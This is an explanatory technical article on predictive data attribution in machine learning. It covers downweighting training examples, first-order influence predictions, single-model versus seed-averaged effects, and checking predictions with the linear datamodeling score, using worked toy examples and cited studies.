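# Data attribution by downweighting training examples: predicting how a model would change if chosen training data were removed

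## How can removing training data be written as a change of weights?

Data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on the examples in its training data. In one branch, predictive data attribution, researchers try to predict, without retraining, how a model would have behaved if chosen examples had been left out of its training data. They want these predictions so they can trace an output back to the data behind it, or find the data that makes a model worse.

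*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the example of an artist whose work is in a new model's training data. The model later generates something that looks related to that work. To judge whether the artist's work contributed, one would want to know how probable the output would have been if the model had been trained without any of it. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, since the model might have produced the same thing from other people's pictures.

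The most direct way to learn how removing training examples would change a model is to retrain it without them, but this takes a new training run for each set of examples removed. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, wanted the effect of each example separately, and judged that retraining for every one was already demanding at around a hundred examples. Gunn notes that large models can have trillions of examples. Nearly all the methods that need less computation start by replacing the yes-or-no choice of including an example with a number that can vary smoothly, so that calculus can be used.

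### Training in small steps

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete language model in one short Python file. It has about 4,000 parameters and learns to produce names letter by letter. Gunn uses it for experiments.

Training uses a loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example. In microgpt, the loss on a name is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the letters that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss on that example. Training repeats this step many times, and a number called the learning rate sets how long each step is. microgpt takes 1,000 steps, each on one name. It uses Adam, a common optimizer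 that computes each step from running averages of past gradients and of their squares, whereas plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient.

### The weights

Number the training examples from 1 to $n$ and give each a downweight $w_i$, which is 0 if training uses the example as normal and 1 if training ignores it. In the simplest setting, where training takes the examples one at a time and goes through them once, Gunn's weighted step is

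$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - (1 - w_i)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_{i-1}).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the parameters after step $i$, and $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The formula has no separate learning rate because one can include it in the loss. Setting $w_i = 0$ gives an ordinary gradient step, while setting $w_i = 1$ makes the second term vanish, so the step leaves the parameters unchanged.

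The learning algorithm $A$ is the whole training procedure, seen as a function: the list of downweights $w$ goes in, and the final parameters come out. Everything about training other than the weights belongs to $A$, including the architecture, the learning rate and the starting parameters. A measurement $\varphi$ then turns the parameters into a single number. It could be the loss on a test example, or, in the case of the artist, the probability that the model produces the disputed image. The two together make up the response function,

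$$f(w) = \varphi(A(w)),$$

which maps the weights directly to the measured output.

Now let $D$ be the deletion set, the examples we might remove, and let $1_D$ be the vector with a 1 for each member of $D$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $f(0)$ is the output of the actual model, $f(1_D)$ is the output of the model trained without $D$, and the change is $f(1_D) - f(0)$. If removing the artist's pieces makes the probability of the image fall sharply, they were a cause of the image, but if the probability barely changes, the model would have produced it without them. Gunn would find $D$ by searching the training data for the artist's work, so the answer also depends on the search. Any copy the search misses has a 0 in $1_D$, so it stays in the training data and still affects the model.

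This set-up does not require gradient descent. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) illustrates it with linear regression, where $A$ returns the parameters that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and $f$ has an explicit formula in the weights. For a deep network, $f$ has no such formula, so evaluating it at a new set of weights requires training again. A prediction method is meant to be a fast substitute for $f$. Gunn holds the random choices of the run fixed, whereas much other work averages over them.

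### A run of two steps

A model with one parameter illustrates all of this. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the loss on an example $x$ is $(\theta - x)^2/2$, whose gradient is $\theta - x$. Each step therefore moves $\theta$ halfway towards the current example. The training data are the number 2 followed by the number 4, and the measurement is the final value of $\theta$.

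With both examples at weight 0, the first step takes $\theta$ from 0 to 1 and the second takes it from 1 to 2.5. With the 2 removed, the first step leaves $\theta$ at 0 and the second takes it to 2. With the 4 removed, $\theta$ reaches 1 and stays there.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | After step 1 | After step 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): both examples kept | 1 | 2.5 | |
| (1, 0): without the 2 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
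| (0, 1): without the 4 | 1 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

Training on the 2 moved the parameter by a full unit, but removing the 2 changes the result by only half a unit, because the later step towards 4 halved the difference. An example's effect therefore depends on the rest of the run as well as on its own gradient, and can't be determined from the size of its step alone.

### The first-order prediction

Since $f$ is now a function of ordinary numbers, one can ask how fast it changes as each weight leaves 0. Those rates are the partial derivatives of $f$, and together they make up its gradient, written $\nabla f(0)$. (This is a gradient with respect to the data weights, with one entry per example, whereas the gradient in a training step has one entry per parameter.) If $f$ were a straight line in every direction, its slopes at 0 would tell us everything about it. The first-order prediction treats it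 as though it were:

$$f(1_D) \approx f(0) + \nabla f(0) \cdot 1_D.$$

The product on the right is the sum of the derivatives for the members of $D$. Once we know the derivatives, we can forecast the result of removing any set of examples with a few additions.

In the two-step run, a weight $w_1$ on the first example leaves $\theta$ at $1 - w_1$ after the first step and at $2.5 - 0.5w_1$ after the second, so the derivative of the final value is −0.5. The same calculation for the second example gives $2.5 - 1.5w_2$ and a derivative of −1.5. The predictions for removing the 2 or the 4 alone are therefore 2.0 and 1.0. Both are exact because the loss is quadratic and each example appears only once, which makes the output linear in each weight taken separately. In a neural network the output generally follows a curve as the weight changes, so the slope at weight 0 gives only an estimate of the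 output at weight 1.

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. A common way to assess a model's error is to refit it many times to differently weighted versions of the same data. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, 2018) replaces the refitting with a linear approximation in the weights, which can be faster by an order of magnitude. Statisticians call this approximation the infinitesimal jackknife and had mostly used it to prove theorems. The list of derivatives is called the influence function.

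### Upweights and other conventions

Most earlier papers use the opposite convention, in which 1 keeps an example and 0 removes it. Ilyas and Engstrom give each example an upweight $u_i$, which multiplies its loss during training. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses only ones and zeros, in a list that records which examples are in the training set. The two conventions are equivalent, since $u = 1 - w$.

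The signs do need care. Write $F(u) = f(1 - u)$ for the same response as a function of upweights, and $\mathbf{1}$ for the list of all ones. The full dataset now sits at $u = \mathbf{1}$, and removing $D$ means moving to $\mathbf{1} - 1_D$. The first-order prediction becomes

$$F(\mathbf{1} - 1_D) \approx F(\mathbf{1}) - \nabla F(\mathbf{1}) \cdot 1_D.$$

The minus sign appears because the derivative with respect to an upweight is the negative of the derivative with respect to the matching downweight. In the two-step run, the upweight derivatives are +0.5 and +1.5, and both removals lower the result. If the measurement is a loss, removing an example with a positive upweight derivative should lower the loss, which means the example was harmful. A reader who mistakes the upweight derivative for the effect of removal would conclude that the example was helpful.

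Two other conventions express removal as a perturbation $\varepsilon$. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average loss over all $n$ examples, where each has weight $1/n$, and adds $\varepsilon$ times the loss on one of them. Removing that example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) measures the perturbation relative to the example's own contribution to the update, so removal means setting $\varepsilon = -1$.

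| Convention | Example kept | Example removed | In terms of $w$ | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downweight $w$ | 0 | 1 | $w$ | Gunn |
| Upweight $u$ | 1 | 0 | $1 - w$ | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Perturbation of the average loss | 0 | $-1/n$ | $-w/n$ | Deng and colleagues |
| Perturbation of one contribution | 0 | $-1$ | $-w$ | *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* |

Gunn switches to downweights because they are "cleaner". Every prediction of this kind expands $f$ around the existing model. With downweights, that model corresponds to $w = 0$, so the expansion is in powers of $w$ itself, and there is no vector of ones to subtract first. A deletion set of 20 examples is a vector with 20 ones and zeros everywhere else, however large the dataset. The switch only simplifies the notation, but this helps more once second and third derivatives are involved.

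### What a fractional weight means

Fractional weights let us take a derivative, even though we don't need to predict the effect of removing three tenths of a painting. The derivative at 0 describes how a function changes just next to 0, and a function defined only for whole inclusion and whole removal has no values there.

With a weight of 0.5, training reaches the example at its usual place and applies half of its gradient. In the two-step run, $w_1 = 0.5$ takes $\theta$ to 0.5 and then to 2.25. This differs from cutting the example in half, and from including the example in every second run and averaging the outputs. The average is also 2.25 here, but only because this response is a straight line between 0 and 1. With Adam, a half weight does not mean half a step, because halving a gradient halves its contribution to the running average of gradients but quarters its contribution to the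 running average of squared gradients, and Adam divides by the square root of the latter. A weight can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a weight of −1 doubles the example's gradient.

Gunn uses fractional weights to trace the whole path from keeping a set of examples to removing it. The deletion set is the 18 names that contain the letter "x", and Gunn measures microgpt's loss on the name "max". Gunn trains with all 18 names at weight 0, then at 0.1, and so on up to 1, and plots the loss against the weight. The first-order prediction is the tangent to this curve at its left end, and the quantity to predict is the curve's height at its right end.

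### What stays in place when a weight goes to 1

A weight of 1 cancels an example's gradient but keeps the step at which training would have used it, the order of the other examples, and the total number of steps. Deleting the example from the dataset and retraining from scratch is a different operation and can give a very different result.

The two-step run shows that removal by weight and removal by rebuilding can change the result in opposite directions. Suppose someone deletes the 2 from the file and starts a program that always takes two steps, returning to the top of the list when it runs out of data. Both steps now go towards 4, first to 2.0 and then to 3.0. Removal by weight lowered the result from 2.5 to 2.0, but rebuilding raises it to 3.0 because it replaces the step towards 2 with another step towards 4.

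microgpt is a program of this type. It shuffles the list of names and then counts through it for 1,000 steps, so with a shorter list other names move up into the vacant places. The shuffle also draws on the same stream of random numbers that afterwards supplies the starting parameters. A list of a different length uses up a different amount of that stream, and the model begins from different parameters. The tokenizer, the part that turns text into numbers, changes as well if the deleted names were the only ones with some letter, because microgpt builds its alphabet from the names in the file. Anyone who stripped every name with an "x" from the file would get a model that has no such letter, and the loss on "max" would have no value at all. Under Gunn's weights the "x" keeps its place in the alphabet. The model never sees it in a name, though all the remaining names still train the model to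 give it a low probability.

When each training step averages gradients over a batch, removing an example can either leave the divisor at the full batch size or reduce it. Hara and colleagues define removal so that the sum of the remaining gradients is still divided by the full batch size. If the 2 and the 4 of the small example form a single batch, one step of averaged gradient descent goes from 0 to 1.5. Without the 2, the step goes to 1.0 if the divisor stays at two and to 2.0 if it drops to one. Setting $w_i = 1$ keeps the divisor at two, so the other examples in the batch do not gain influence from the removal.

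Under Adam, the parameters can move even when a slot is left empty and the current gradient is zero, because the optimizer's running averages carry over from one step to the next. In microgpt, the average of gradients keeps 85% of its value at each step. In plain gradient descent, subtracting an example's contribution from the parameters is equivalent to taking it out of the batch. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this equivalence fails under AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW divides by the root of a running average of squared gradients, so the step is not a linear function of the gradient. The weight therefore has to act on the loss or the gradient before the optimizer processes it, which is where Gunn places it. Deng, Hu and colleagues take an example out of a single update, while Gunn's downweight applies each time training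 comes back to the example.

No weight can undo what happened before the run began, because it lies outside $A$. Suppose the developers discarded a near-copy of one of the artist's paintings because the original was already in the dataset. Setting the weight of the original to 1 does not bring the copy back, although a developer who had never collected the original would have kept the copy. Nor can a weight undo the artist's influence on a quality filter that someone tuned with the artist's work among its examples. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training a model for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, which introduces a similar limit because the weights then account only for data that comes after that point. If developers fine-tune an existing model, the artist's pieces may have affected it during the earlier training, and a weight in the later run cannot remove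 that effect.

Gunn requires that the trained model contain no information about example $i$ when $w_i = 1$. Strictly, this holds only if the tokenizer, the order of the data and the filtering do not depend on the example. With these restrictions, the question "What if this training run had ignored these pictures?" has a single answer, which one can check by training again. The question "What if the developers had never collected these pictures?" has many possible answers, because they depend on what the developers would have collected instead and how long they would have trained.

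The distinction matters most when a system's own behaviour determines what data it gets next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* follows the usual convention for such systems, in which the perturbation suppresses an example's direct contribution to the update, but the event that produced the example still happened. Skipping an update doesn't change the later examples in a fixed dataset, but in adaptive learning it may change how the model acts and therefore what data it collects. Weights over the original examples don't describe that change in the data.

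## Is the question about one trained model or the average over training runs?

The response function has a single value for each set of weights only if every random choice in training stays the same. In microgpt those choices are the starting parameters and the order of the names. Larger systems also choose at random which examples share a batch. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Two runs on the same data with different seeds end with different parameters and often different outputs. On parallel hardware, even the same seed may not reproduce a run exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers.

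Write $f_s(w)$ for the response when training uses seed $s$. Removing the deletion set $D$ changes the output of that run by

$$\Delta_s(D) = f_s(1_D) - f_s(0).$$

Single-model attribution means predicting this number for the seed that produced one particular model. Average-model attribution means predicting its mean over seeds,

$$\mathbb{E}_s[\Delta_s(D)] = \mathbb{E}_s[f_s(1_D)] - \mathbb{E}_s[f_s(0)].$$

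Ilyas and Engstrom introduced the single-model setting because earlier methods, including the datamodels of Ilyas, Park and colleagues, could only predict how a learning algorithm behaves on average. Judging how well a method works requires first deciding whether it is meant to predict one trained model or the average over training runs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* describes separating what a method is meant to predict from how it approximates it as a major lesson of recent work on attribution.

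### The same two examples in the other order

The two-step run trained on the number 2 and then on the number 4, moving the parameter halfway towards each. A different shuffle would put the 4 first. The first step would then move $\theta$ from 0 to 2, and the second would leave it there because it is already at 2. Removing the 2 from this run doesn't change the result. If the 4 is removed instead, $\theta$ stays at 0 after the first step and moves to 1 at the second.

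| | Order 2, 4 | Order 4, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both kept | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Output without the 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Change from removing the 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Output without the 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change from removing the 4 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.25 |

The 2 had no effect on the model trained in the second order, and that is the right answer for someone asking about that model. Someone who is about to shuffle the data and train should expect the 2 to raise the result by 0.25, although it never changes the result by that amount in a single run.

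Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, saw a similar dependence on order in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They swapped the first two images of the digit 1 and left the rest of the order alone. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. The scores came from approximate methods, so some of the difference may be due to the approximation, unlike in the two-step run, where the true effects differ.

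### The error that comes from chance

Suppose a method predicts the number $p$ for the output at weights $w$ without knowing the seed, and let $m = \mathbb{E}_s[f_s(w)]$ be the average output. The error in one run is

$$p - f_s(w) = (p - m) + (m - f_s(w)).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and the cross term $2(p-m)(m-f_s(w))$. The cross term averages to zero over seeds, since $p - m$ is the same for every seed and $f_s(w)$ averages to $m$. What remains is

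$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(p - f_s(w))^2\big] = (p - m)^2 + \mathbb{E}_s\big[(f_s(w) - m)^2\big].$$

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term the reducible error and the second the irreducible error. A method that predicts $m$ reduces the first to zero. The second is the variance of the output over training runs, which does not depend on the prediction $p$. In the two-step run with both examples kept, the best prediction is 2.25. It is off by 0.25 whichever example comes first, so the irreducible error is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.

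Fixing the seed removes this term. $f_s(w)$ then has only one possible value, so $m$ equals that value and the variance is zero. All of the error is reducible, so a perfect prediction is possible. It may still be hard, because the prediction has to match details of the run that an average would smooth out.

The size of the irreducible part varies a great deal. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained three networks on many random subsets of their training data, with several seeds for each subset. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio over test examples was 3.43 for the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on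 Wikipedia text.

A ratio of 3.43 means that the data account for only about 23% of the variance in a single run's output. Even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate at only 0.48 with single-run outputs, compared with 0.92 and 0.85 for the two language models. BERT and GPT-2 usually start from pretrained parameters that all runs share, which may be why chance matters less for them. The ratio also depends on how much data the subsets leave out, because removing less data generally changes the output less, while the noise from the seed stays about the same.

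### Getting the average from single models

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that predicting a single model is harder than predicting the average. If a method predicts every individual run perfectly, averaging its predictions over seeds predicts the average perfectly too, but a method that predicts the average perfectly may be wrong about every individual run.

Perfect predictions for single runs also give the average effect, which is by definition the mean of the single-run effects. If the predicted effects of removing the 2 are −0.5 in one run and 0 in the other, the average is −0.25. The single-run effects can't be recovered from the average, because −0.25 could come from an effect of −0.25 in every run or from effects of +10 and −10.5.

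But the argument is about perfect methods, so we can conclude less from it about real ones. Averaging over seeds reduces errors that vary independently from seed to seed, but not errors that all the seeds share. If a linear prediction overstates the effect of a removal in every run, its average overstates it too. A method may also be badly wrong about each run and still be accurate on average because its errors cancel. So an imperfect method may do better at either task, and only experiments can show which.

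Averaging also takes a lot of compute. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's single-model method, differentiates through a training run, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training one model, for each measurement. Averaging over $R$ seeds multiplies that by $R$, so twenty seeds would take the equivalent of 60 to 100 training runs per measurement. Averaging also divides the variance due to the seed by $R$, a fact Vary and colleagues use in their calculations, so their ratio of 3.43 would drop to 0.69 with five seeds and 0.17 with twenty.

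For a single deletion set, it would take less compute to retrain directly, with twenty runs on the full data and twenty without the set. The derivatives save compute when there are many deletion sets to compare, because the same derivatives can be used for all of them. Neither option is realistic for the largest models, since few developers could afford to train even a second copy.

### The case for the average

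The main reason to prefer the average is that we may learn little about the data from its effect in one run. In the second order of the two-step run, the 2 had no effect because the parameter happened to be at 2 already. A developer who concluded that the 2 is useless and dropped it from the next dataset would be relying on a coincidence that the next shuffle may not repeat.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) develop a theory that treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. They want to predict how this distribution changes when examples are removed. They give two reasons against fixing the seed instead. Training can be chaotic, so a small change in the data can lead to quite different parameters even when all the random choices are the same. And if the batch size is fixed, deleting an example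 can shift the step at which every later example appears, though downweighting avoids this second problem.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a practical task. They trained a small Swin transformer to classify images, using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten different seeds. For each model, they used influence functions to find the 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss most, and retrained with the same seed without those images. Then they averaged the predicted changes in loss over the ten models, chose one shared set of 5,000 images to remove, and retrained again. Both approaches improved test accuracy over training on all the images, and the shared set improved it more on average.

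If the predictions for single models had been perfect, a set chosen for each seed should have done at least as well as a shared one. The result therefore shows that these predictions were a better guide to the average than to individual runs. It doesn't show that single-run effects are unpredictable, because the experiment used an approximate formula, and averaging ten noisy estimates would have improved the choice of images even if every run had responded to the data in the same way. A method that calculates each run's derivative exactly might give a different result.

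### Effects on the spread of outputs

If the target is a distribution over training runs, removing data can change more than its mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also consider the variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures the overall difference between two distributions. For two equally large samples of a single number, one can calculate this distance by sorting both samples, pairing their values in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences within pairs.

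In the two-step example, training on both numbers gives an output of 2.0 or 2.5, depending on their order. Removing either number makes the output the same in both orders, so the variance falls from 0.0625 to zero. The Wasserstein distance is 0.35 for removing the 2 and 1.27 for removing the 4. The two examples therefore matter equally by variance, but the 4 matters far more by mean or Wasserstein distance.

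Real networks show the same kind of disagreement. In a small regression problem, removing one training point had the largest effect on the mean prediction at a test input. Removing its neighbour changed the mean only modestly but greatly increased the spread of predictions across runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained two networks, one that predicts the strength of concrete and one that reads handwritten digits, after deleting random sets of training examples, and ranked the sets by their effects. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance shared 47% and 54% of their sets, respectively, in the two networks. For mean and variance, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about what two unrelated rankings would give. These figures are rough because there were only 20 deletion sets, so each top tenth contained two.

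Changes in the variance across training runs are harder to predict than changes in the mean. Influence functions did find digit images whose removal reduced the variance, and retraining confirmed this. But in a broader comparison, only differentiating through the training run predicted changes in variance well.

Whether the mean effect is enough depends on what a developer plans to do. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by a full point in one run out of ten on average, so the mean effect is the same. A developer who will train only once can count on a gain only from removing the first. A developer who will train many models and keep the best would do better to remove the second, since ten runs give a 65% chance that at least one shows the full gain.

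Their own measure of influence is how easily one could tell, from a quantity such as the test loss, whether training had included the example. They argue that for training in many small steps, a single number can summarize this, namely the distance between two bell curves of equal width, one for training with the example and one for training without it. To avoid hundreds of retrainings, they estimate this number from the gradients of a single run, so the estimate depends on their theory about how the effects of separate steps combine.

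### Why influence functions work in deep networks

The distributional view may also explain why influence functions work in neural networks at all. The classical formula needs only the finished model. To estimate the effect of removing example $k$, it moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k(\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. Neural networks have many minima, and different runs end in different ones.

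Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead follow one run of gradient descent and track how its parameters would respond to slightly downweighting one example. They prove that if the run settles into a local minimum, this response converges to the one in the formula, except for any component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof assumes that the steps shrink at a suitable rate and that the parameters approach the minimum quickly enough, but the minimum need not be unique. One can therefore train several models, use the formula to shift each one's parameters, and treat the results as approximate samples of the models that retraining would produce.

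In a small network trained on the concrete data, the correlation between the tracked response and the formula rose to about 90% late in training. The part along flat directions made almost no difference to the output.

A second argument starts from the Boltzmann distribution, an idealized distribution of trained models that gives more probability to parameters with a lower loss. In the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest minima, no other small shift of the parameters is better at turning the old distribution into the new one.

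The convergence proof is about the derivative of each run, so it supports single-model predictions as much as average ones as long as the change in weight is tiny. Removing the examples completely changes their weight by 1, and retraining with the same seed may then end in a different minimum. The formula only shifts the old minimum, so it will be wrong about that run. It can still be right about the distribution over runs if about as many end near each minimum as before. The proof doesn't guarantee this, and if the removal made one kind of minimum much more common, the formula would be wrong on average too.

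### When the effect of one example is smaller than the noise

The noise matters most when $D$ contains a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) studies this case by treating a trained model as a random draw from the posterior, a probability distribution over models determined by the data. The effect of removing an example is then the difference between two random draws, so it has a variance as well as a mean.

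They used small datasets so they could test every pair of training and test examples. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained a network ten times with each training example and ten times without it, keeping the last five checkpoints of every run, which gave 50 models on each side. They then used a t-test to compare the effect on each test image with the noise. The p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce an effect at least that large, so it would average about 0.5 if an example had no effect.

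When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value for the true effect of removal was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. So most of the noise came from the starting parameters, and on CIFAR-10 the typical effect was indistinguishable from chance either way. More complex networks were noisier. On the digits, with only the batches varying, the average p-value was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, even though the transformer had slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer network.

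Nguyen and colleagues conclude that one should trust attribution only for pairs whose effect is consistently larger than the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. Finding them takes repeated training, because an approximate method can give stable scores even when the true effects are mostly noise. On the digits, one such method, which compares the directions of gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effect had 0.331.

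Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained the concrete network with 500 seeds, then with 500 seeds again after removing each of four examples in turn. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero across individual models, but it approached 90% between means taken over hundreds of seeds. They describe leave-one-out prediction, which predicts the effect of removing one example, as "not broken, just noisy". The experiment covered only four examples and one small network, but it shows how ten runs could miss a small, real effect that hundreds would reveal. The predictions are less useful to anyone who plans to train only once, because random variation between runs will be much larger than an effect of that size.

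Neither experiment counts against single-model attribution. Nguyen and colleagues compared every model trained with an example to every model trained without it, so the two models in most pairs had different seeds. When both models use the same seed, the effect of removing the example is a definite number, even if it is small compared with the differences between seeds.

### Auditing a model and choosing data for the next one

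An audit of a deployed model usually needs an answer about that particular model. The artist's disputed image came from one model, so the results of training with other seeds wouldn't settle whether the artist's work contributed to it. Gunn considers the single-model definition more useful and more demanding, and that seems right for this purpose. The answer can be checked by retraining only if the developer has kept the starting parameters, the order of the data and the other random choices.

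The average over training runs is the better guide if the artist objects to the practice of training on such work. The claim that including the pictures makes close imitations likely is about training runs in general, and any one model could produce more or fewer imitations than is typical.

For a developer who has to retrain a model without some of its data, the question involves both one trained model and an average over training runs. The existing model is fixed, but its replacement will probably have a new seed. In that case, the expected change is the average output of models trained without the data minus the existing model's output. If the existing model turned out unusually good or bad by luck, retraining would probably change the output even with no data removed.

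The average over training runs is the natural target when choosing data for the next model, because the new run will have its own starting parameters and data order. The spread across runs also matters, because a developer who can afford only one run may reasonably keep an example that does little for the average loss but makes a bad run less likely.

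## How is a prediction checked against retraining?

To check a prediction about a deletion set, one can retrain the model without that set and compare its outputs with the prediction. A convincing test has to cover many sets. Single examples are a poor choice because their effects are often smaller than the noise between training runs. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed testing large random deletions instead. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is now the standard way to compare attribution methods.

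### The linear datamodeling score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a measurement, such as the loss on one test example.
2. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half of the data. Call the examples left out of subset $j$ the deletion set $D_j$.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the actual output, $f(1_{D_j})$.
4. Calculate the predicted output for each subset, $f(0) + \nabla f(0) \cdot 1_{D_j}$, or whatever sum of scores the method uses in its place.
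5. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks.
6. Repeat this for other test examples, using the same trained models, and average the results.

Park and colleagues add up scores for the examples that are kept, while step 4 adds up derivatives for the examples that are removed. Once the signs are converted, the two sums differ only by a constant, so they rank the subsets in the same order.

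The correlation in step 5 is Spearman's. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the measurement is a loss and there are four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted change | Predicted rank | Actual change | Actual rank |
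|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Q | 0.02 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| R | 0.03 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| S | 0.04 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |

The rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2 and the score is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the ranks, so the score stays at 0.8, even though the average error falls from 0.225 to 0.05.

Four subsets are too few for a reliable test, since a random ordering would score 0.8 or more one time in six. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models are enough when results are averaged over many test examples. The same models can be used to test any number of attribution methods. Vary and colleagues published outputs from 12,000 training runs of ResNet-9, covering 300 subsets with 40 seeds each.

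With few subsets, the score also tends to be too close to zero. The expected error is $3(\tau - \rho)/(M+1)$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, five of the six pairs agree, so $\tau$ is 0.67. After correcting for this error, Vary and colleagues could estimate the score from 32 subsets as accurately as the ordinary calculation did from 96.

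### What a high score doesn't establish

A method with a high LDS may still be wrong about the size of every effect. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of several datasets does the most harm. But the artist in the earlier example wants to know how far the probability of the disputed image would fall, and a correct ranking of random subsets doesn't show that.

Some researchers also report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, gives both measures for GPT-2, based on 400 retrainings. Like the rank correlation, the Pearson correlation stays the same if all the predictions are multiplied by ten. The two differed by at most about 0.02 in the 220 settings that Vary and colleagues compared. To test the size of the predictions, researchers have to compare them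 directly with the outputs, for example by mean squared error.

Random subsets are also very unlike the deletions people usually ask about. If the artist has 20 pictures in a large dataset, a random half of the data will leave out all 20 about once in a million draws. A typical half leaves out about ten of them, along with half of everything else. The score depends on how much data the subsets omit. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, for instance, scores close to 1 when the subsets omit 1% of the data and lower when they omit 20%.

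Deliberately chosen sets are also a harder test because the examples with the most extreme scores tend to include some whose importance the method has overestimated. The average result over random subsets can be good even if the predictions for such sets are far off. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) therefore also uses a brittleness test, which counts how many of the top-ranked examples one has to remove before the model's prediction for a test input flips.

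Finally, the LDS tests sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output that is 1 if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The four groups are equally important, so a sum of scores predicts the same change for removing groups 1 and 2 as for removing groups 1 and 3, although only the first removal changes the output.

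### Retraining with one seed or many

The number of times to retrain on each subset depends on what the method is meant to predict. If it predicts the average output over training runs, the usual protocol, as described in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), is to train on each of the $M$ subsets with $R$ different seeds and compare the prediction with the mean of the $R$ outputs. This takes $MR$ training runs.

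The mean of a few runs still contains noise, which lowers the score of even a perfect method. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, the Pearson correlation falls from $\rho$ to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues measured a median ratio of 3.43 for ResNet-9. At that ratio, a perfect method would have an LDS of only 0.77 with five seeds per subset and 0.92 with twenty. For BERT, where the ratio was 0.19, it would score 0.98 with five. A low LDS may therefore reflect the noise in training more than the quality of the method, and testing more subsets doesn't help.

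Estimating $\lambda$ from the differences between runs on the same subset makes it possible to undo the reduction, and two seeds per subset are enough. Vary and colleagues used this estimate to calculate what the score would have been with five seeds, and needed two to five times fewer training runs than the five-seed protocol for the same accuracy. Attribution scores also vary with the trained model used to compute them, and averaging them over several models usually raises the LDS. A comparison between two methods can therefore mislead if one averages over more models.

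When a prediction is about one particular model, each retraining must use that model's starting parameters and data order. The removed examples therefore stay in their places in the data but get a downweight of 1, so they have no effect on training. One run per subset is then enough, and a perfect method would score 1.

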